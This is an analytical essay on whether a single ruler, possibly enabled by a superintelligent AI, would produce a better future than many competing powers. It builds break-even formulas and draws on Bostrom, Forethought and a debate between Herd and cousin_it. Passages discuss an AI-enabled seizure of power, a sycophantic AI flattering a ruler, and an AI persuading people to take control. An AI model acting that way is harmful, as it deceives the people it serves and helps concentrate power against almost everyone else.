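# When one ruler would be better than many: break-even conditions between conflict losses and breadth of values

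## What is being compared and how value is counted

Many independent powers or a single ruler can hold final authority over a civilisation. Independent powers can trade and learn from each other. They can also arm, threaten and fight, and they lose whatever they spend or destroy in doing so. A single ruler would avoid most of that loss, but would shape the future by its own values, which may include only a small part of what is valuable. Which arrangement would lead to a better future depends on how much the rival powers would destroy and how much of value the ruler would fail to create. Philosophers who write about the very long run have worked on parts of this comparison, often with advanced artificial intelligence in mind as the way a small group might come to rule.

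Suppose ten equally strong powers together control every resource within reach. One covers its territory with cities, another keeps its territory wild, and a third, a religious power, founds monasteries. The other seven pursue aims such as learning, pleasure and the glory of their founders. Some of them occasionally go to war, and all of them keep armies even in peacetime. Now suppose instead that the city-builders have beaten or absorbed the other nine. War stops and the armies shrink to police forces, but nobody founds monasteries unless the city-builders also value them. The ruins left by war are easy to count, but people in the city-builders' world may never notice that what the other powers valued is missing.

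### Singletons and multipolar worlds

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called the single-authority case a "singleton". He took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and applied it to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within its reach.

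A singleton need not be a tyrant. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart, or a political party that controlled every government. Bostrom also counts a moral code that people everywhere follow and enforce, provided that it coordinates behaviour across the world. A singleton may contain many people with separate goals, as a liberal democracy does, and those people may decide its policy by voting. The complaint about narrow values therefore applies fully only to singletons whose values are narrow. A democratic world republic might keep the ten peoples from war and still let the monks have their monasteries, though it might also outlaw monasteries by majority vote. The trade-off is sharpest when one person or a small group holds the top position, and "single ruler" is the plainer term for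 that case.

In a multipolar world, several independent powers persist and none can overrule the rest. These powers need not be states or be at war.

Bostrom argued that a singleton could end arms races, which are costly even when no war follows, and prevent a scramble for space in which competitors burn up the resources they are competing for. But he also warned that the singleton could turn out bad. In a world of many states, one that ruins its economy may lose ground to its competitors. Its people can emigrate, foreign inventions seep in, and more successful neighbours serve as a model for reformers. None of this happens under a bad singleton, because it has no neighbours. Anyone who sums up a ruler's future in one number therefore has to allow for errors that nobody will correct. Trying to create a singleton by force, against opponents with significant power, could also be ruinous, and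 a comparison of two settled futures leaves out those losses unless someone adds them.

### A scale from 0 to 1

The scale used here sets *attainable value*, the value of the best use of all available resources, at 1. A future that contains nothing of value scores 0, and one in which the bad outweighs the good scores less than 0. A future that scores 0.2 realises a fifth of the value people could have made from the same resources.

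*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, uses gambles to define what it means for one future to be "a fifth as good" as another. It sets the value of extinction, in which humanity dies out and leaves no morally valuable successor, at 0. It sets the value of a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1. If someone finds the city-builders' world exactly as good as a gamble with a 20% chance of a best feasible future and an 80% chance of extinction, then that world has a value of 0.2 for them. The method works for any ranking of prospects that satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which require, among other things, that the evaluator can compare every pair of prospects. MacAskill concedes that some reasonable moral views violate these axioms, and the scale doesn't work for people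 who hold those views.

MacAskill's 1 is slightly below the maximum attainable value because he defines it by a percentile. This doesn't affect the comparison, since changing the top of the scale multiplies every score by the same number, and a future twice as good as another stays twice as good. Moving the zero does change the ratios. If the multipolar future scores 0.4 and the ruler's future scores 0.2, the ratio is two to one. Moving the zero to what was 0.1 changes the scores to 0.3 and 0.1, a ratio of three to one, although the world and the ranking are the same. A statement such as "conflict removes a third of the value" is also about a ratio, so it has no definite meaning without a fixed zero.

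Besides wasting value, rivals who carry out threats against each other could push a future below zero, meaning that an empty universe would have been better. Extinction need not score exactly zero for everyone. A person who expects aliens to settle this part of the cosmos if humans do not might score human extinction by what the aliens would do with it.

### Whose value

A score is always relative to an evaluator's values. The city-builders would score their own world close to 1, while the power that kept its land wild would score it close to 0. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives a similar example about space. Certain environmentalists might think the only good outcome is to keep most of the accessible universe as a nature preserve for ever, while people who think a planet of flourishing lives is better than barren rock would see the preserve as losing most possible value.

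The score doesn't require objective moral truth. Someone who believes in moral facts can read it as closeness to the correct view. For someone who doubts them, MacAskill suggests reading "correct" as the preferences that person would have after some ideal process of reflection.

The choice of evaluator can change a score by a factor of thousands. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one, with war gone and the Earth a natural paradise. In their illustration, evaluators for whom value has an upper limit give this world 0.8. An evaluator for whom value keeps growing with the resources used gives it 0.0001, since nearly all of the accessible universe remains idle. A plain average of one 0.0001 and two 0.8s is about 0.53. That average assumes that the gap between extinction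 and the best feasible future matters equally to all three evaluators, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call arbitrary. In another of their examples, a cautious option beats an ambitious one under this assumption but does much worse under a different, also defensible, way of putting the views on a common scale. It is therefore safer to run the whole comparison with one evaluator, and repeat it with another if needed.

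### Why most futures score low

Moorhouse and MacAskill use "no easy eutopia" to name the claim that only a narrow range of likely futures has a value near 1, unless people make serious, coordinated efforts to bring about the best outcomes. A single flaw can ruin an otherwise splendid future. For example, a rich and free society might own digital minds as property, or forbid the most valuable goods much as most countries now forbid most recreational drugs, and its citizens might still be perfectly content.

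They illustrate the claim with a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected product halves with every factor added. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures score below 0.034. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, some fifteen times the expected value. In reality the factors may not be independent, and if good rulers or good institutions tend to get many things right at once, the expected value would be higher than in the toy model.

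The argument from moral theory does not depend on that model. If value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would realise only about one part in twenty billion of what was possible, because some twenty billion galaxies are within reach. Resources would also have to go to almost exactly the right thing, since the best uses are probably far better than the ordinary ones. Views on which value has a ceiling are mostly just as demanding, according to the paper. Some behave like proportional views in practice, and on others a tiny quantity of bad things is enough to spoil the total. A great future is easy to achieve only on a narrow class of views, which the paper rejects as implausible on other grounds.

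They admit that the conclusion is counterintuitive. Anyone who accepts it should prefer a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction to a guarantee of many futures that seem wonderful. A reader who finds that unacceptable has some reason to doubt the premises, and the comparison between one ruler and many depends heavily on them. For an evaluator who gives the common-sense utopia a value of 0.8, a reasonably kind ruler already delivers most of what is attainable, so even modest losses from war could make one ruler the better option. For a demanding evaluator, a ruler whose values are slightly off may achieve almost nothing, while ten powers with ten different aims give ten chances that someone is pursuing the right one on a tenth of the territory.

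MacAskill has revised his estimate of the future's expected value, given that humanity survives. In *What We Owe the Future* he put it at less than 1% of what it might be. Arguments about moral agreement and bargaining brought him closer to 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5–10%, as he and Moorhouse report in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). This range is his considered judgement and doesn't come from a formal model. It matters because it affects how much we could gain by ensuring survival compared with improving the futures in which we survive. If survival has a probability of 80% and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best, MacAskill calculates that removing every risk to survival would gain 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would gain 72%.

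The 5–10% is an average over every kind of surviving future, so it is not a score for either the multipolar world or the singleton. An average of 8% might mean that nearly every future scores about 0.08, or that eight futures in a hundred score 1 and the rest score 0. A sole ruler of unknown character brings the outcome closer to the second case.

### Concentrated power and threats

In the same essay, published in August 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how a civilisation might hit such a narrow target. One possibility is that most people with power come to understand what is best and want to bring it about. In that case even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future, because the dictator would work out what matters and do it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this. Moorhouse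 and MacAskill think such wide agreement is unlikely, and put more hope in a world where only some people, perhaps a small minority, aim at the good and get much of what they want by bargaining with everyone else.

Forethought then names the obstacles to this more hopeful path, two of which are in tension. One is concentration of power, because if only a few people have power, it is less likely that any of them holds the right moral view. The other is value-destroying threats, which groups with different values use to extort concessions from each other. Forethought warns that if people carry out such threats, the future could lose most of its value or turn out worse than extinction.

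A single ruler has no rivals to threaten but is the extreme case of concentrated power. Dividing power among many groups represents more moral views but also lets those groups extort and fight one another. The essay does not work out how bad threats would have to be before concentrated power became the better option. Break-even models are meant to calculate this. In the simplest one, a single ruler is better if the share of the multipolar future's value lost to conflict exceeds the share by which the ruler's future falls short of that value. A broad and democratic singleton might avoid both dangers, though Forethought also lists poor collective decision-making as an obstacle, since a majority may ban what it does not care for and people may vote to show loyalty to their group.

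### Value and legitimacy

The break-even models compare only how much value different futures would contain. They do not address whether it is permissible to seize sole power to bring about the more valuable one. MacAskill's essays likewise leave aside whether a great future must come about by a just or legitimate process. He also notes that a person may think one outcome more valuable than another, and hope for it, but still think it wrong to choose it, for instance because it is wrong to take large risks on behalf of other people.

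Scoring futures only by their value can miss part of the objection to a single ruler. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the danger that advanced AI lets a tiny group make all the important decisions. The harms include the political disempowerment of almost everybody, which would leave most people with no meaningful say in the choices that shape their lives. An evaluator who thinks this is bad in itself can give the ruler's future a lower score. But no score can capture the objection that nobody has the right to take that say away from people, however well things go afterwards.

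There are also practical reasons not to seek sole rule, even if it scores highly. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why people with the correct moral view would be more likely than others to win a contest of force. Forethought gives an example suggesting that most people would add little value to the future by seeking power. It imagines someone with a billionth of the world's power, in a world where moral views never converge. The future is on track to realise one hundred-millionth of the value it would have if that person held all the power. A lifetime of successful power-seeking might multiply the person's share a hundredfold, which would raise that fraction to one millionth. If moral views do tend to converge, Forethought thinks a dedicated person can raise the quality of the future by more than one part in a million without seeking power. It makes an exception for people who could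 multiply their own power enormously. This exception is awkward because only those people could realistically become sole ruler.

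## The basic model: a fixed loss against one ruler's overlap

Suppose an evaluator thinks that ten rival powers would together realise half of attainable value if they never armed or fought, and that arms and wars will destroy a fifth of that half. Their future is then worth 0.4 of attainable value. A single ruler's future is better only if it is worth more than 0.4, which depends on who the ruler is. Nobody knows that in advance, so the simplest model assigns some probability to a good ruler and the rest to an ordinary one.

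The breadth value, m, is the share of attainable value that a multipolar world would realise if it lost nothing to conflict. The loss fraction, λ (lambda), is the share of m that conflict removes on average. The multipolar future is therefore worth m(1 − λ).

For the single ruler, g is the chance that whoever ends up in control is good by the evaluator's standard. A good ruler would realise a share h of attainable value, and any other ruler a share l. The expected value of the ruler's future is the average of h and l, weighted by their chances:

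s = g·h + (1 − g)·l

This is the ruler's *expected overlap*. Real rulers come in more than two kinds, but the comparison depends only on the average s, so h and l can stand for the averages of two groups. The break-even formulas below were derived for this report, while some of the inputs and a few close parallels come from published work.

### Solving for the break-even point

The two futures are equally good when m(1 − λ) = s. Solving for λ gives the break-even loss:

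λ* = 1 − s/m

The fraction s/m is the value of the ruler's future relative to that of a multipolar world at peace. If the ruler's future is worth 40% as much, conflict has to destroy more than 60% of the multipolar world's value before the ruler is the better option.

With illustrative values of m = 0.5, h = 0.8 and l = 0.05, a one-in-five chance of a good ruler gives s = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20 and λ* = 0.60. Rivals could lose more than half of what they might have achieved and still do better than the ruler. With an even chance of a good ruler, s rises to 0.425 and λ* falls to 0.15.

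An evaluator who already has a view about λ may prefer to ask how likely a good ruler would have to be. The same equation, solved for g, gives

g* = (m(1 − λ) − l) / (h − l)

If conflict removes a fifth of breadth value, the multipolar future is worth 0.4 and g* is 0.35/0.75, or about 0.47. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* argues that many of the ways power becomes concentrated select for people with bad values. If so, that threshold would be hard to meet.

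The equation also gives the overlap that a good ruler would need:

h* = (m(1 − λ) − (1 − g)·l) / g

With λ at 0.2 and an even chance of a good ruler, the break-even overlap h* is 0.75. With one chance in five, h* is 1.8, which is above the maximum possible overlap of 1. At this λ, even a perfect ruler would be worth the risk only if the chance of getting one were at least about 0.37.

The table gives λ* for other values of g and h, with m still at 0.5 and l at 0.05. "None" means the single ruler is ahead even if the rivals lose nothing.

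| Chance of a good ruler (g) | h = 0.4 | h = 0.6 | h = 0.8 | h = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.15 | none |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.13 | none | none |

If conflict removed a quarter of breadth value, one ruler would be better in only five of these twenty cases, and in all five the chance of a good ruler is at least 50%. When h is 0.8, each increase of ten percentage points in g lowers the break-even loss by fifteen percentage points.

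When g = 0.2, four rulers in five are ordinary, so a small improvement in them lowers λ* four times as much as the same improvement in the good ones. Raising l from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers λ* from 0.60 to 0.52. For the good rulers to have the same effect, h would have to rise from 0.8 to 1. Anyone who uses the model should therefore consider carefully what a mediocre ruler would do, as well as how likely a benevolent one is.

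### When the amount of conflict makes no difference

If s is at least as large as m, the singleton is better even if the rivals never fight. In the running example, this happens once g reaches 0.6. Past that point, evidence that the rivals would keep the peace affects only how much better the singleton is.

At the other end, if s is zero or less, the singleton never wins while λ is below 1, because a multipolar world that loses even nine-tenths of its value still has some left. A mildly bad ordinary ruler is enough to produce this case. If l is −0.2, so that an ordinary ruler's future is somewhat worse than an empty universe, and h and g stay at 0.8 and 0.2, then s = 0.16 − 0.16 = 0. The expected gain from a good ruler exactly cancels the expected loss from an ordinary one. A negative l is hard to rule out. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) points out that the future under a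 permanent dictator could lie anywhere between "maximally bad" and "maximally good", depending on what the dictator wanted.

Some singletons fall between these extremes, with values nearly as broad as those of the rivals they replace. An example in Forethought's essay fits the model almost exactly. In it, small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone on Earth, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the world government also reduces cultural and moral diversity and locks in more authoritarian control, which lowers the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times.

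In the terms used here, λ is 0.01 and s is 95% of m, so λ* is 0.05. The loss is well below break-even, so the governments should stay separate. Forethought uses the example against "Maxipok", Bostrom's rule of thumb that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Following the rule would mean choosing the world government, which is the worse option.

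The mistake becomes plain when one writes the singleton's advantage as two terms:

s − m(1 − λ) = λm − (m − s)

The first term is the value that a singleton saves by ending conflict, and the second is the breadth that it gives up. In the bioweapons case they are 1% and 5% of m, for a net loss of 4%. Forethought similarly splits the effect of any action into an "existential impact", which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe, and a "trajectory impact", which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. Someone who considers only existential impact will always favour a ruler who makes the world a little safer, even if the resulting future is dull or narrow.

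### Counting a chance of total loss

The loss fraction λ is the expected share of value lost. If rivals have a 10% chance of destroying everything and otherwise lose nothing, λ is 0.10, the same as if they were certain to waste a tenth of their value. Waste applies only to futures that survive, so a 10% chance of total destruction with 10% waste otherwise gives λ = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.

λ is a share of value, not of resources, so the model can accommodate the many people who would much rather accept a certain waste of a tenth of all resources than a one-in-ten chance of extinction. If a modest amount of resources can nearly fulfil an evaluator's values, the waste adds little to λ, while the chance of extinction still adds its full 0.10. The two losses are equal only for someone who values resources linearly. g is also measured in value. Since gambles define the scale, a one-in-five chance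 of a ruler worth 0.8 contributes 0.16 by construction.

The closest published template for this calculation is the "SF model" in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). It approximates the expected value of the future as S × F. S, for surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century (one that leaves value within 0.1 percentage points of zero). F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if that loss does not happen. When total destruction is the only loss that conflict causes, S corresponds to 1 − λ and F to m.

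The correspondence fails if S includes dangers that a single ruler would face too. Suppose any civilisation, united or divided, has a 10% chance of dying from a cause unrelated to rivalry. That risk multiplies both sides of the comparison by 0.9, so it cancels. Forethought likewise ignores survival in later centuries because it assumes no available action changes it. So λ should contain only the losses that come from having rivals. An evaluator who puts a whole estimate of general extinction risk into λ makes the singleton look better than it is.

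Human extinction might not destroy all future value. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if humans died out and most other mammals did not, another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. He suggests that preventing human extinction might be worth about 75% less than it seems if such successors would do as well on average as humans. On that view, a 10% chance that rivals wipe out humanity adds about 0.025 to λ instead of 0.10. Few evaluators will put much trust in those odds, and a war could also kill the animals that might have replaced humans. But the possibility of successors favours the multipolar world, since extinction is the loss that a single ruler is most often supposed to prevent.

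### What it costs to win and keep control

So far the ruler has arrived free of charge. In practice someone has to defeat or absorb the other powers, perhaps by war, and then has to keep new rivals from forming. Write κ (kappa) for the expected share of the ruler's value that these efforts destroy, including the chance that the struggle for control ruins everything. The ruler's future is then worth s(1 − κ), and the break-even loss becomes

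λ* = 1 − s(1 − κ)/m

With an even chance of a good ruler and κ at 0.1, λ* rises from 0.15 to about 0.24. If λ is 0.2, the required chance of a good ruler rises from 0.47 to 0.53. A violent path to power loses much more value. Suppose the bid for power has a 30% chance of setting off a war that destroys everything, and otherwise the ruler uses 5% of all value on police and guards. Then κ = 1 − 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 0.34, and λ* is 0.43. When κ and λ are equal, the losses from the two kinds of conflict cancel, and one ruler is better only if the ruler's aims are more valuable than those of the rivals put together.

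In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Boyce and Bruner (2009) analyse a small-scale version of the same exchange, a game in which players can give up part of what they own to protect everyone's property. When each player does what is best for itself given what the others do, nobody contributes. A king who protects property and pays for it with a tax can eliminate the conflict. The tax corresponds to κ, a known and moderate cost that reduces λ to zero.

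Grossman's (2002) *Make us a king* comes closer to a full break-even condition, because its king is selfish. In the model, identical people choose to produce or to rob producers, and producers spend some of their resources on guarding. Producers guard too little because they don't consider that guarding also discourages other people from becoming robbers. Under anarchy, output is 1/(1 + θ)² of its potential, where θ (theta) is the effectiveness of robbery. At θ = 0.5, a third of the people are robbers, producers spend a third of their resources on guarding, and output is four-ninths of its potential, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.56. A king can impose enough guarding, but he taxes for the benefit of a ruling elite. Grossman shows that if robbery is effective enough, everyone, including would-be robbers, is better off with the king.

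Two features of the model make kings look better than they would on a cosmic scale. First, Grossman's king cannot tax as he likes, because people who keep too little of what they produce can turn to robbery instead, and the more effective robbery is, the tighter this limit. A ruler whose subjects could neither rob him nor do without him would face no such limit. Second, everyone in the model wants the same thing, consumption. The king can take too much, but he cannot fill the country with things his subjects consider worthless, which is an evaluator's main fear about a ruler with narrow values.

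The formula with κ also omits failed bids for sole power, which leave several powers in place, probably poorer and more heavily armed than before. Someone deciding whether to support a bid would have to include that outcome, weighted by its probability.

### When even the multipolar future is expected to be poor

A breadth value of 0.5 is generous compared with some careful estimates. Forethought reports an estimate of 5–10% for the value of a surviving future, which has a midpoint of 0.075. If m is 0.075 in the running example, and h and l stay at 0.8 and 0.05, a one-in-five chance of a good ruler still gives s = 0.20, but that is now more than two and a half times what the rivals would achieve in perfect peace. The chance of a good ruler needed to match peaceful rivals falls from 0.6 to about 0.03, or to about 0.013 if conflict removes a fifth of the rivals' value. Even a ruler who is certain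 to be of the ordinary kind does better than the rivals once conflict removes more than a third of their value (λ > 1/3).

The break-even loss λ* depends only on the ratio of s to m, so it does not change if a stricter evaluator marks down m, h and l by the same proportion. A low m favours a single ruler only to the extent that the evaluator marks down s proportionally less than m. This weakens the argument that if a divided world would waste nearly everything anyway, there is little to lose by gambling on a ruler who might get things right.

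Good rulers might escape it, since they count as good by pursuing roughly the right thing, but ordinary rulers would not. If l is 0.05 and m is 0.075, one ruler with the wrong values achieves two-thirds of what all the rivals achieve together. It is hard to see why an evaluator strict enough to give the rivals 0.075 would be so lenient towards that ruler. If l is zero instead, the singleton draws level with peaceful rivals at g = 0.094, still far below the 0.625 required when l is zero and m is 0.5. But a strict evaluator will also count fewer people as good rulers, and if g falls along with m, the singleton's advantage disappears.

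The figure of 0.075 is also a poor estimate of m, because some of the futures behind that average have a single ruler. If a fifth of them did and those were worth 0.02 on average, the rest would have to average about 0.089. More importantly, Forethought's estimate already includes losses from conflicts that humanity survives, since threats are among the obstacles the essay covers. Multiplying 0.075 by 1 − λ would therefore count those losses twice. The estimate is more like m(1 − λ) than m, and the only loss left to subtract is the chance that rivalry ends in extinction.

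### When breadth and conflict go together

The formulas use one value of m and one value of λ. If an evaluator is unsure about both, multiplying their averages gives the wrong answer whenever the two are correlated.

Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of multipolar world. In one, institutions work well, m is 0.8, and conflict removes nothing. In the other, m is 0.2 and conflict removes half the value. The first is worth 0.8 and the second 0.1, so the expected value is 0.45. Using the average m of 0.5 and the average λ of 0.25 instead gives 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Someone who relied on that figure would prefer a singleton worth 0.40, even though it would make the future worse in expectation.

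The error arises because the plain average of λ gives equal weight to losses in both worlds, although the violent world has much less to lose. The right λ is the share of total expected value that conflict removes, which here is 0.05 out of 0.5, or 0.10. This is below the break-even loss of 0.20 at s = 0.40, so one ruler is worse than many. In general, the expected value of m(1 − λ) equals the product of the averages of m and 1 − λ, minus the covariance of m and λ, which measures how much the two vary together. Here the covariance is −0.075, which accounts for the gap between the product of the averages, 0.375, and the expected value, 0.45.

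An illustration from Forethought suggests that the mistake can be large. It supposes that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a flourishing value of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with a flourishing value of 1% and a 38% risk. The average flourishing value is 10% and the average risk is 20%, so multiplying 10% by the 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 0.08. The true expected value is about 0.096. This gap is modest, but the effect on the argument for a singleton is far greater. If someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run, and the expected value of the saved future is only 1.9%. Removing the whole 20% risk would therefore gain about 0.004, not the 0.02 calculated from the averages. Weighted by value, the loss fraction is just under 0.04, so a ruler whose only benefit was preventing catastrophes would have to match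 more than 96% of the breadth value to be worth having.

MacAskill thinks this pattern is the likely one, because a world that needs saving is probably uncoordinated or badly governed in other ways too. But the opposite is also possible. In its essay on moral diversity, Forethought argues that a wider range of values among the powerful makes moral trade possible and probably improves people's reflection, but also makes conflict and failures of coordination more likely. If the variety that raises m also raises λ, the worlds with the highest m lose the largest share of their value to conflict. If we reverse the earlier example, so that conflict halves the value of the world with m = 0.8 and spares the one with m = 0.2, the expected value is 0.30, below the 0.375 that the averages give. An evaluator using the averages would then wrongly reject a singleton worth 0.35. Which pattern prevails is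 an unsettled empirical question, so an evaluator should calculate each world's value before averaging.

The ruler's value may also vary between worlds, since a violent and badly run world seems likely to produce a worse ruler than a peaceful one. If the singleton in the first example were worth 0.40 in both worlds, it would be the better choice in the violent one, where the rivals realise only 0.1. But if it were worth 0.75 in the well-run world and 0.05 in the violent one, its average would still be 0.40, and the rivals would do better in both, by 0.8 to 0.75 and by 0.1 to 0.05.

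## Estimates of how good a single ruler would be

The basic model requires the chance of a good ruler, g, and a good ruler's overlap, h, neither of which can be looked up. Very few people have guessed at them. The most explicit guesses come from a 2026 online debate about what would happen if an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, obeyed a single person or a small group. Seth Herd expected a good result in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026). His opponent, who writes as cousin_it, expected a terrible one. They swapped drafts for about ten rounds, each rewriting to answer the other, and still disagreed when they published.

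Neither of them wants such a ruler, and both would prefer that nobody build this kind of AI, or that it act on human morality instead of one person's orders. Herd ranks one ruler above many partly because he doubts that large numbers of people could keep the peace if they had AI that can invent weapons. He also fears that each additional project might lose control of its AI, and says that without this fear he would be undecided between one ruler and many.

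### Secure power and honest advice

Herd puts the chance of "good to very good" outcomes at 90–99% if one powerful person gains control of a superintelligent AI and can keep that power for as long as they like. For the people most likely to end up in that position, he puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1–10%. The 90–99% includes a "substantial chance" of near-optimal outcomes, for which he gives no figure.

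Herd suspects that powerful people have modestly worse temperaments than average. But he calls a person basically good if they wish others well more than they wish them ill, and he thinks this covers the vast majority of people, including most of those whom psychologists would class as psychopaths. In his view, how such people behave depends largely on their circumstances, and a ruler whom nobody could overthrow, with an AI that made everything easy and told the truth when asked, would be in better circumstances than anyone before. He expects this ruler to behave better at once and to become a better person over the following decades or centuries. On his view, then, g depends more on the values a ruler ends up with than on those they start with.

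History seems to be strong evidence against this, but Herd gives several reasons to discount it. One is that no past ruler was safe. Most monarchs risked death or torture, for themselves and their families, if they lost power, and he thinks fear and competition made them worse. The 80,000 Hours profile on power concentration similarly argues that leaders who were certain to rule for ever would have no rational motive to silence or torture dissidents, although spite and fanaticism would remain as motives.

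Past rulers also needed things from the people they mistreated. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for rubber, and the United States destroyed Native American peoples for their land. In Herd's longest example, late Russian serfdom, the nobles were mostly selfish and seldom sadistic, and some of the worst abuses came from landowners squeezing their serfs to escape ruin. He admits that everything he knows about serfdom comes from asking AI models, so the example carries little weight as history. A ruler with an AI workforce, by contrast, would not need anyone's labour or land, and could make every subject richer than a king at almost no cost.

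Herd's remaining reason is ignorance. He estimates that famines caused by bad management under dictatorships killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, though he notes that the ratio depends on how one counts deaths that rulers foresaw and accepted. He cites a Soviet regional party chief who promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, slaughtered so many animals that later output collapsed, and killed himself in disgrace. Officials had strong reasons to tell their superiors what they wanted to hear, but a competent and loyal AI would not.

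It is hard to see what historical evidence could count against an argument of this form, because nearly every cruel act brings the person who commits it some profit, pleasure or safety, so one can nearly always blame the incentive. A commenter on Herd's post objected on roughly these grounds, arguing that ordinary evil consists in hurting people for a small gain, and that a record of rulers who did so shows that they were bad people. Herd replied that profit stops being a motive once an AI can produce as much as anyone could want, and that a good future on average requires only that the ruler have more empathy than sadism. This reply works if the gains that tempt rulers are material, but it is weaker for gains that abundance cannot supply, such as obedience, revenge or the conversion of unbelievers.

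### The case that such a future would be terrible

cousin_it draws the opposite lesson from Leopold. The same king, in the same years, was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese. What differed was how much power he had over each group, and cousin_it thinks that abuse mostly follows the size of that gap. A ruler with a superintelligent AI would hold more power over everybody than Leopold held over the Congo.

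cousin_it does not find it reassuring that this ruler would need nothing from his subjects. The early United States had no need of Native Americans or their labour, and that did not protect them. Herd can answer that the settlers wanted land, which a ruler with whole galaxies to spend would hardly miss. cousin_it's reply is that someone so rich might well keep a few favourite creatures in comfort, but need not choose existing humans. He could design new ones, or keep some people and discard the rest, and nobody would have any recourse.

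Even a ruler who meant well towards everyone could impose an ideology or a religion. cousin_it's examples are conversion therapy for gay people and the Soviet project of creating a "new man". Such a ruler would pass Herd's test of goodwill, and the people he changed might eventually approve, but an evaluator who did not share his beliefs would still give the future a low score.

cousin_it also treats history as a ceiling. If people were as good by nature as Herd supposes, rich societies would not tolerate so much homelessness that they could easily prevent. The homeless are not rivals to anyone, and housing them would cost a small part of national income. This is a fairer test than Leopold, since fear and greed explain less of the neglect. But housing still costs something today, and voters have to agree on how to pay for it. Herd's ruler would only have to give an order.

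The two writers also disagree about how secure power affects a ruler. 80,000 Hours notes that secure rulers would have no incentive to keep promoting other people's interests, and would be tempted to abandon their good intentions whenever these became inconvenient, since they would face no repercussions. Security removes incentives both to harm people and to serve them, which leaves the ruler's own preferences, and Herd agrees that these would decide the outcome.

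### Who wins, and who advises the winner

MacAskill argues that the process of becoming a global dictator selects for Machiavellianism and sadism, and 80,000 Hours thinks people willing to seize power are quite likely to have other bad traits.

Suppose one person in a hundred is cruel enough to produce a very bad future. Herd thinks the real share is lower, though he accepts that such people are over-represented in positions of power. For this selection to make one winner in ten cruel, which is the top of Herd's range, a cruel person would have to be eleven times as likely as anyone else to win. That advantage could build up if a future ruler had to win several contests in a row, since an advantage of a little over two to one in each of three contests multiplies to about eleven.

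Selection might also be milder than it used to be. Someone who takes power with an AI workforce may need more technical foresight than Stalin did, and less intrigue and appetite for dominating other people. 80,000 Hours says a person might even take control reluctantly, to stop a race to build unsafe AI, although it doesn't find this line of thought compelling. Herd adds that people often gain power because others find them trustworthy, and that decent people might overcome their scruples about seizing it if an AI told them that the alternative was disaster. But an AI that could persuade decent people that the world needs their rule could persuade vain people even more easily.

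Herd relies heavily on this adviser. He grants that current AI is highly sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, but he thinks a system that did this without knowing it would be too confused to be superintelligent, so a ruler who wanted flattery would have to order it. Herd thinks a person would remember giving an order to soften the truth, unlike ordinary self-deception, and that the sort of person who seizes power would see such an order as weakness.

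cousin_it thinks the ruler would never accept an honest adviser in the first place. Rulers have always wanted yes-men, and he points to the US government's demand that the AI company Anthropic place no restrictions on how it used the company's AI. A flattering AI would then let the ruler drift into a private world in which other people seemed less important and less real. That demand concerned an AI that refuses instructions, whereas Herd's adviser obeys them and merely answers truthfully, so the example fits loosely. But politicians do something closer to what cousin_it fears. As Forethought observes, they pick advisers who already share their worldview, and ask how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. Herd himself concedes that leaders collect flatterers, double down on bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that they may well tell their AI to flatter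 them.

Even if the ruler receives honest advice, it may change little. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that his main worry about the future is less that people won't know what is right than that they won't care. He gave the example of factory farming, where anyone can easily find out how the animals live, but many people who love their pets deliberately choose not to. A ruler could likewise hear a flawless argument that digital minds suffer and keep using them. Herd lists this mistake among the main risks, and hopes that a ruler who gains nothing from it will eventually correct it.

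Herd's hope depends on the ruler having a long time and not closing off his options early. Herd thinks people rarely bind themselves against changing their minds, because doing so gives up freedom, and he finds it implausible that someone would choose a dull future and never reconsider in all the centuries available. But a long time helps only if nothing irreversible happens first. If the ruler has a 2% chance each year of starting an open-ended moral inquiry and a 1% chance of permanently ruling it out, for example by editing his own mind to remove doubt, the inquiry comes first in only two cases out of three, however long he lives. That proportion depends on the ratio of the two chances, which nobody knows.

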